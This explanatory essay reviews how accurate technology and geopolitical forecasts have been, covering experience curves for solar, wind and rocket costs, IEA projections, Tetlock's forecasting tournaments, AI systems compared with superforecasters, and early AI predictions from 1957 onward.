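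*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting formulas using data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and beer. The data covered between 10 and 39 years for each technology. Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was left out of the final comparison. Its extra constant had allowed it to fit random fluctuations that did not recur.

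The final comparison used 37,745 forecast errors, though many came from overlapping periods and were not independent. The square root of the error in log cost started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each year of the horizon, reaching about 0.42 at ten years. Squaring that gives an error of about 0.18, which is a factor of about 1.5 if the logarithms are base 10, as they appear to be in one of the paper's charts. Differences between technologies were roughly ten times as large as differences between the formulas, so the choice of formula matters less to a forecaster than whether the technology is unusually erratic.

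Wright's small advantage is also less useful than it looks, because the test gave the formula actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

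### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors from Moore's law should be. They treated the natural logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n.

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Shocks accumulate in this model. If a shortage of materials raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

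The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends that average for t years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- **Future shocks.** Each year's shock has variance K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so t years of shocks contribute tK².
- **A mistaken trend.** The average of m past changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies this average by t, which multiplies its variance by t², so the mistake contributes t²K²/m.

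Past shocks are independent of future ones in this model, so the two contributions add up:

variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m).

A ten-year forecast based on 20 past changes, with yearly noise of 0.1, has a variance of 0.01 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.15. The square root is 0.39, so the typical error is a factor of e^0.39, or about 1.5. If the forecast cost is $100, about two-thirds of outcomes should fall between $68 and $147. At 20 years, the typical error grows to a factor of 1.9. With only five past changes, the ten-year error is a factor of 1.7.

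Noise of 0.1 is realistic for a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also noisier, and the line they fitted gives almost exactly 0.1 at that rate. For such a technology, an error of 0.39 in log cost equals about four years of progress. Even if the technology followed the model perfectly, a ten-year forecast of when it would reach a target price would be right to within three years only somewhat more than half the time. Mullins's audit used the same three-year tolerance, so some of the misses recorded there may have been unavoidable.

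The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record. Allowing for this multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises the typical error in the example from 0.39 to 0.41.

### The correction for correlated shocks

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only five past changes for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon in the predicted way, but the average squared error was about twice what the formula implied.

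One explanation is that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond therefore replaced n with v(this year) + θ × v(last year), where v is an independent shock and θ measures how much of it carries over. The variance of the error becomes

K² × A* / (1 + θ²), with A* = −2θ + [1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²] × (t + t²/m).

If θ is zero, this is the original formula. A θ of 0.63 fits the observed errors best. In the ten-year example, that raises the typical error from 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7.

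The fit is good partly because Farmer and Lafond chose the value of θ that matched the errors they were trying to explain. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records, the average was only about 0.25. The correction may compensate for something else, such as trends that change, and they acknowledge that a single value for every technology is probably wrong. Still, one value matched the size of the errors at nearly all of the 20 horizons, which would be unlikely if the model were badly wrong.

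The choice of technologies is a more serious limitation. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone making forecasts at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The results therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and an investor choosing among new technologies should expect larger errors.

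They also published a forecast of future solar panel prices. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt of capacity, and they expected it to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030. Their method gives a middle forecast of about 30 cents for 2023, with a two-thirds chance of a price between 15 and 62 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 price at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents in 2013 dollars. The forecast was good, but one success with such a wide range is weak evidence that the stated probabilities were right.

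### Experts against models

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert judgement against models based on versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. They compared forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. Both the experts and the models had given ranges that should have contained the actual cost 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did.

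The models' middle forecasts were also closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because models that were only as good as the experts would still be closer for at least five of six technologies about 11% of the time. The technologies also shared the same subsidies and the same decade, so the six comparisons were not independent. The evidence that experts' ranges were too narrow is more convincing, because it agrees with the overconfidence in the 1964 Delphi study.

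Models and experts were both too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. A model fitted to past costs can't predict such a change, and the error formula will understate the risk if progress in many technologies speeds up at the same time.

*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power costs also fell far more in five years than experts had expected in 2015. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the new cost forecasts were 50% lower than the old ones.

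But experts have also been too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. Lowering every expert forecast would have improved the wind forecasts but made the nuclear ones worse.

Elaborate computer models can also do worse than a simple trend. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* examines the assumptions in models of the world's energy system. On average, modellers had assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but they fell by about 15% a year. The assumed rate would leave costs at 77% of their starting level after ten years, compared with 20% at the actual rate. Extending the long-run decline in panel prices of about 10% a year would have given roughly 37%, which is still too high but much closer. Some modellers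 also set a minimum cost, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

### Official forecasts of solar power

The best-known errors are in forecasts of how much solar capacity the world would build. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra showing that each edition since 2002 raised the previous edition's solar projections.

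*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the projections assumed yearly installations would stay near their current level. Each year the agency updated the starting point to match the latest installations, but still projected a flat line from there. If installations grow by 30% a year, after five years they will be 3.7 times what a flat projection predicts.

The agency's defenders can fairly argue that these were scenarios based on particular government policies, not predictions, so it should not be blamed for failing to foresee new subsidies. But the errors all went in the same direction for many years, and an analyst could have learned from them without knowing which policies would come next. The problem was also specific to renewable energy. A later study of the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were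 largely accurate, but those of solar growth were much too low.

Extending solar power's growth trend would have produced a large error in the other direction. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that, on past growth, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They compared this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2024 solar supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity was about a fifth of the energy people used. The IEA's figure now looks too low, but the trend's date for 20% of all energy is far too early. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from a steady trend, and they gave no error range for the 20% projection.

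The latest official forecasts again show annual solar additions staying roughly flat. The IEA expected the world to add about 3.6 terawatts of solar capacity between 2025 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). That is roughly 600 gigawatts a year, about the same as its estimate for 2025. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports a similar pattern in a longer-term scenario based on current policies. The agency's record is a reason to doubt these forecasts, but growth has to slow eventually. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at recent growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036.

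### New tests in 2025 and 2026

Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 figures on solar and wind costs and split each cost into parts. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, and so have the other costs of building a solar plant, such as installation and permits. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Manufacturers reduced the cost of wind power partly by making turbines larger, which probably made them harder to install.

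A forecaster who looks only at the total cost can miss a slowdown of this kind. Suppose turbines make up half of a $100 cost and become 4% cheaper each year, while the other half stays the same. After 25 years the total is $68. Applying the 4% decline to the whole cost would give $36.

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that by 2050 solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour and wind $43, with wind never falling much below $35. The solar figure assumes that costs decline steadily over time. Under Wright's law, with slower growth in production, it would be $12 to $15. The wind forecast assumes a minimum cost, and that kind of assumption failed for solar power. The minimum for wind is better supported because it comes from nearly three decades of data, but a cheaper way to install turbines would still invalidate it.

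Their tests cover only part of the forecast. They fitted the model to five-year periods and checked whether it could predict which countries would have unusually high or low building costs. The correlation between forecast and outcome two years ahead was 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. They repeated the wind forecast without the latest data and got statistically equivalent results. But the worldwide trends, which matter most for 2050, rest on one short record for each technology, so their confidence in these trends comes mainly from earlier tests on other technologies.

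They then compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 large models of the economy, energy and climate. About 85% of the scenarios had higher solar costs than their middle forecast, largely because the modellers had started from outdated prices. Some scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than already exists. Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that the large models have improved and are now much closer to trend forecasts. However, agreement between two forecasts for 2040 cannot show that either is accurate.

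A test on rockets shows how much Wright's law depends on forecasting production. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) uses data on 4,405 launches. The average cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,900 in 2025, or 21% for each doubling of cumulative payload. Terzi and Nicoli fitted several versions of the law to data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years. Actual costs stayed within the error range of the most accurate version until 2023, but all versions seemed likely to underestimate the fall in prices. Payload grew by 4% a year from 2000 to 2019, then 31% a year after 2020.

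The rate of learning also changed over time. Costs fell by 17% per doubling during the Cold War and by 44% afterwards. Terzi and Nicoli's main forecast is $300 per kilogram by 2040, with payload growing by 13.3% a year. That growth would produce fewer than three doublings, and at 21% per doubling, the rate for the full 65-year record, the cost would still be about $2,000. The forecast therefore appears to rely on the much faster decline of recent years.

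### Technologies without a price history

These methods need a product that people already make, a stable unit such as a kilowatt-hour, and at least several years of prices. Even then, comparing prices per unit can be misleading, since a television today does far more than one from 1960. Trend lines for AI capability have a similar problem because test scores have no natural unit.

For a new product, the forecaster also has to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water, and finds that reasonable choices of this kind lead to materially different forecasts. Suppose two regions have each built one gigawatt of electrolysers, and one then builds two more. If the regions learn from each other, total production has doubled, and a 20% learning rate cuts costs by 20% in both. If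 they don't, costs fall by 30% in the region that built more and not at all in the other.

When there are too few prices to fit a trend, experts can help by judging the technology. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted to each site. Researchers then use the learning rates of similar past technologies. In a check on solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, although very wide forecast ranges could also produce a high overlap.

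Cost curves cannot predict when a technology will be invented. Researchers had no price series for gene therapy in 1964, and there is still none for electricity from fusion. A long trend in performance can also stop when engineers reach a physical limit, as the semiconductor roadmap's missed clock-speed targets show. Even an accurate cost forecast does not predict a technology's effects, as Patrick Dixon's prediction about telephone lines showed.

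## Forecasting tournaments since the 1980s

Forecasts of events such as a treaty, a war or the first success of a new drug depend on judgement, because nobody can predict them by extending a price trend. Since the 1980s researchers have tested this judgement in forecasting tournaments, where many people give probabilities on the same precise questions and the organisers score everyone by the same rule. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these contests as a level playing field that shows which people, teams or algorithms produce better probabilities, and on which topics.

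Tournaments remove several obstacles that kept Muehlhauser from learning much from old forecasts. Organisers write the resolution criteria before anyone answers. Participants give probabilities, so researchers can check their calibration. A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, gives participants no reason to exaggerate. Organisers can also randomly assign participants to different forecasting methods, which auditors of old forecasts could not do. However, researchers have to wait for the outcomes, so they mostly ask about the near future.

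### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Each made forecasts about two nations inside their field and two outside it. They gave the chances of outcomes that covered every possibility without overlapping, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same over the next five years. As Muehlhauser points out, a random guesser would be right a third of the time on such a question, so Tetlock had a much firmer baseline than the one in Mullins's audit.

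In the book, specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields, much as Wise had found for technology. They also had trouble beating a forecast based only on how often leaders, policies or economic indicators had changed in the past. Many people remember the book as proof that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues object in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it did not show this.

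Tetlock found that experts' thinking style mattered more to their accuracy than their credentials did. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds made better forecasts than those who explained everything with one big theory. Luu reached the same conclusion about futurists, but Tetlock's evidence is stronger because he measured thinking style with a questionnaire and scored everyone by the same rules.

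Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but Muehlhauser found that it fell less over about five years than others' descriptions had led him to assume. Hardly any ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, so the book could not show whether experts can forecast further ahead.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a four-year tournament between five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won every year by a wide margin.

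*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's experiments during the first two years. Participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and could update their answers until a question closed. They all had university degrees, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population. Everyone who answered enough questions received the same basic payment regardless of accuracy, but leader boards showed the best scores.

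The researchers randomly assigned some participants to about 45 minutes of training in probability. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to guard against overconfidence. They also assigned some people to work alone, some to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some to discuss the questions in online teams.

After the first year, the researchers took the best five forecasters from each of 12 groups, about the top 2%, and placed these 60 "superforecasters" in elite teams. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores here are half the published ones because the project used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

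| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, with training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle period, training reduced error by 8% for people working alone and by 12% for teams. Working in a team reduced error by 18% for untrained people. Superforecasters' error was 32% lower than trained teams'. These are raw averages, and people chose which questions to answer, so some of the differences could be due to some groups choosing easier questions. In their main tests, Mellers and colleagues adjusted the scores for each question's difficulty and still found that training and teamwork helped.

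*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) extended the test of training to all four years of the tournament. Tetlock and colleagues used this and other work to estimate gains of 8% to 12% from training and 25% to 40% from selecting superforecasters.

Discussion probably helps most when members have different facts to contribute, which may explain why the online teams did well even though discussion did no better than anonymous questionnaires in Dalkey's experiments. Dalkey's students estimated almanac figures in a single session, while the online teams had months to find and share news. In the first year, people who saw only other participants' forecasts, which is close to Delphi feedback, did better than people working alone and worse than the teams.

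### Whether superforecasters are skilled or lucky

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, stayed highly accurate two years in a row on hundreds of questions. The top 2% of any group will include some lucky people, but if luck explained all of their success, their scores would have fallen back towards the average in the following year. Their continued accuracy is strong evidence that some people are better at short-range forecasting than others.

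It is harder to say how much of the advantage came from selection. The researchers put all of the top 60 in elite teams, so they had no equally good group working alone for comparison. Some superforecasters may have improved because they had better colleagues.

A more serious objection is that training and teamwork may have improved forecasting ability less than they appeared to. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the first two years with item response theory, which estimates ability from people's answers to questions of varying difficulty. Once the analysis controlled for other variables, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. The paper also found that strategic ways of responding helped to distinguish superforecasters from other participants, so it is hard to tell why they succeeded.

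A forecaster can improve a score without understanding world politics any better, for example by answering late, when more is known. Mellers and colleagues had found that training and teamwork still predicted better scores after they allowed for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. The two analyses also measure different things. If a team persuades its members to check the news more often, a statistician who removes the effect of that habit will conclude that the team did not raise their ability, even though an intelligence agency would still receive better forecasts. Random assignment supports the claim that training and teams improved accuracy in this tournament, but the reanalysis is a good reason to doubt that a short course made people much better forecasters in general.

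All of these results also come from short-range forecasts. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and Muehlhauser notes that most of the project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead. Most questions were about politics, conflict or economics, and few were about technology. Even within a few months, accuracy fell quickly the further ahead people forecast. Superforecasters' average error was more than three times as large in a question's first week as in its last.

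### Combining many forecasts

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, credit part of the project's success to algorithms for combining forecasts. Instead of a simple average, these gave more weight to people with good records and to recent updates. They also moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, which statisticians call extremising. One common formula is

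p* = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where p is the average forecast and a is a number greater than 1. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

This can help when people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose ten analysts each know a different fact that points towards an election victory, and each puts the chance at 70%. Someone who knew all ten facts would be far more confident than that, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%. If all ten had read the same newspaper article instead, the average would already reflect everything they knew.

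Choosing the wrong value of a, which sets how far extremising pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, makes them worse. If events with an average forecast of 70% actually happen 85% of the time, extremising improves the expected Brier score from 0.15 to about 0.13. If they happen 70% of the time, it worsens the score from 0.21 to 0.23. The Good Judgment Project could learn how far to push its forecasts because questions closed every few weeks, but a group forecasting technologies for 2050 has no such feedback.

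### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues counted participants as experts if the subject was central to their professional work. The table compares their Brier scores with a baseline that always forecasts the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

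| Subject | Horizon | Share that changed | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

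A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, which is easy to beat when most of the events never happen. The hindsight baseline is much harder to beat, and nuclear experts had about half its error on 25-year forecasts. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts.

Expertise gave no advantage in forecasting border changes. Both groups' forecasts had about a third less error than the baseline at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth less at 25 years. One plausible explanation is that experts understood what a country needs to build a nuclear bomb, whereas nobody had equally reliable knowledge of what makes a state break up.

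The results show that some people can forecast some events 25 years ahead, but they are weak evidence about how common this skill is. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every nuclear success. Because people forecast each country at several horizons, the same country is counted several times in the statistical tests. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a "fighting chance". India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, so the question was whether it would go further. The nuclear forecasts were about which countries would acquire an existing technology, which is easier to predict than an invention.

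Participants also found it difficult to adjust their probabilities for longer periods. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in n periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. People who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years usually raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods. Nuclear experts' forecasts came closest to this calculation. Anyone who gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and barely more by 2050 may be making the same mistake, unless they think progress will slow.

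Combining forecasts helped most at 25 years. A sophisticated method, designed to draw out information that only some participants had, did best at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average did slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that over 25 years specialised information matters less and differences between forecasters are mostly random error, which averaging removes.

Good scores can still mislead when the most important event is rare. In 1997 nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. No attack took place, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. One outcome is not enough to tell whose estimate was closer to the true risk.

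### SciCast and Metaculus

IARPA also paid for SciCast, a science and technology forecasting tournament that George Mason University ran from 2013 to 2015. SciCast was a prediction market in which participants used points to change the current probability of an outcome. Questions had yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numerical answers. Participants could also link questions, for example by giving one forecast of a product's release date if a key component arrived on time and another if it didn't.

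Markets of this kind can use a scoring rule from the economist Robin Hanson, one of SciCast's designers. A participant who moves the probability of an event from p to q receives

b × ln(q / p)

points if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it does not, where b sets the size of the stakes. If b is 100, raising a forecast from 40% to 60% earns 41 points if the event happens and loses 41 if it does not. As with the Brier score, participants can expect to do best by stating the probability they believe.

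A common baseline for such markets is the unweighted average of the participants' own forecasts. A market that beats this average combines opinions well, but its participants may understand technology no better than someone who simply extends past trends. An outside baseline would therefore be more informative. SciCast also closed too soon to test any forecast with a horizon of three years or more.

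Metaculus, a public forecasting site that opened in 2015, accepts questions with much later deadlines, including many about science and technology. Its longest-range forecasts are hard to score fairly because a question that asks whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve early only if it does happen. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 inventions a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, and five arrive by 2026. Only those five forecasts can be scored by then, and each gets a poor 0.64. If another 15 inventions arrive by 2040, the forecasts will have been perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.16. An average that covers only resolved questions can therefore understate the accuracy of long-range forecasters.

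Superforecasters are not necessarily better than specialists at forecasting technical subjects. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting weeks or months ahead about as accurately as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. Some questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern unusual events.

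In ForecastBench's first comparison, on 200 questions in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best large language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress at the pace of the time. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant.

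The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives a final probability. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. A preliminary ranking on data questions placed 17 AI entries above the superforecasters. Data questions may suit AI systems because they reward looking up many past figures.

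The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. Superforecasters made them in 2024, and the newest AI systems answered different questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

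Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters see the current market price and can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their similar scores on these questions therefore show that both used the market's information well, but do not show that either added much to it.

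Metaculus provides a better comparison because its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. It compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
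| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine of ten in the spring. The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be chance, but the change from spring to summer could be.

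Choosing good forecasters matters for AI systems too. The ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring, Metaculus had also found that adding weaker bots to a team of ten made its forecasts worse. Averaging can remove random errors, but not mistakes that many bots share.

AI systems have also done well against the public. In August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but the ranking is publicly available.

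Neither test measures skill at forecasting technology decades ahead. ForecastBench starts scoring forecasts after 14 days and adds systems to its main ranking after 50. Metaculus's spring questions opened from 7 January 2026 and resolved by May, so none covered more than about five months. The professionals answered only 99 of them across 17 subjects, or about six per subject, which is too few to tell whether the bots are as good at forecasting technology as elections.

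Researchers could try to get long-range results sooner by having AI systems forecast past events, but the systems' training data or search tools may reveal the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on two sets of resolved ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found that leaked information affected 1.65% of its search results. Even a small leak could matter when the scores are only 0.003 apart. For a 20-year test, researchers would need a system trained only on text from before 2006, with no access to later text.

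## Forecasts of artificial intelligence and their outcomes, 1957 to 2026

AI pioneers, Delphi panels, futurists, surveyed researchers and tournament contestants have all made forecasts about artificial intelligence, so readers can compare these methods on a single technology. Early forecasters mostly expected machines to match human abilities far too soon. Since about 2020, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, but some have still expected the systems to change work faster than they have.

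### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell. They helped found AI research, and with a colleague they had written a program that proved mathematical theorems. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post about the lecture, gives their four predictions for the following ten years.

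| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics value highly | No agreed test |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | Not by 1967 |

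None of the four had clearly come true by 1967. The chess forecast had a horizon of ten years and came true 30 years late. The theorem forecast is harder to date. A human mathematician had proposed the conjecture that the program proved in 1996, so a strict reader could say that the program did not discover the theorem. The music forecast had, on a lenient reading, almost come true when Simon made it, because he told his audience that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting.

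Simon admitted in the lecture that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. One could tell the letter A from the letter O, one played a fair game of draughts, and several knew the rudiments of chess. He and Newell based their forecast dates on these examples and on the speed of recent research. Later forecasters of solar panel costs could extrapolate from a long record, but Simon and Newell had no such record of computers' playing strength.

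In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. He had put "within ten years" in every prediction, so his verdict is defensible only if the dates don't matter.

The chess master David Levy, a sceptic, made a more accurate forecast in 1968, when he bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he won the bet in 1978 by defeating a program called CHESS 4.7. Levy was a weaker player than the world champion, so his forecast was bolder than a bet against Simon would have been. But he was forecasting that something would not happen yet, and such forecasts are correct until the event happens, as it did in 1989 when a computer beat him.

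### The 1964 panel and other early dates

The automation panel in Gordon and Helmer's Delphi study expected slower progress than Simon and Newell did, but was still too optimistic. It expected automatic decision-making to be widely used in management and national planning by 1979. By 2000 it expected a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The organisers defined "understand" as the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. This forecast is one of the clearest in the study, and no machine met it by 2000. General-purpose systems that could read text and diagrams together arrived only in the 2020s, long after a 30% tolerance window would have ended in 2011.

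Two panels, one on automation and one on science, estimated when a direct link between brain and computer would extend a person's intelligence. The automation panel's median answer was 2010, and the middle half of its answers ran from 1985 to 2600. The science panel's median was 2020, and the middle half of its answers ran from 1990 to "never". Because answers varied so widely within each panel, the ten-year gap between the medians means little, and either median alone would have led planners to think the panel knew more than it did.

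Other early forecasts are easy to misjudge because people quote them without their context. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts*, tracked down the originals. Simon, for example, famously said in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". He added that people would keep an advantage in jobs that required flexibility in rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face services. His technical claim was far too optimistic, but his economic claim has held up much better, since robots still struggle with many kinds of manual work that people find easy.

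An even more famous forecast may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could explore the Moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Anyone who includes the quotation when assessing past forecasts may be assessing one that Minsky never made.

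Minsky's undisputed forecasts were vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. John McCarthy, who named the field, was quoted in 1977 as expecting it to take five to 500 years. That range reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be of much use for planning.

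The British mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecasts for artificial intelligence over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his date moved 16 years later, much as the expected date for a cancer treatment kept moving later in Japan's surveys.

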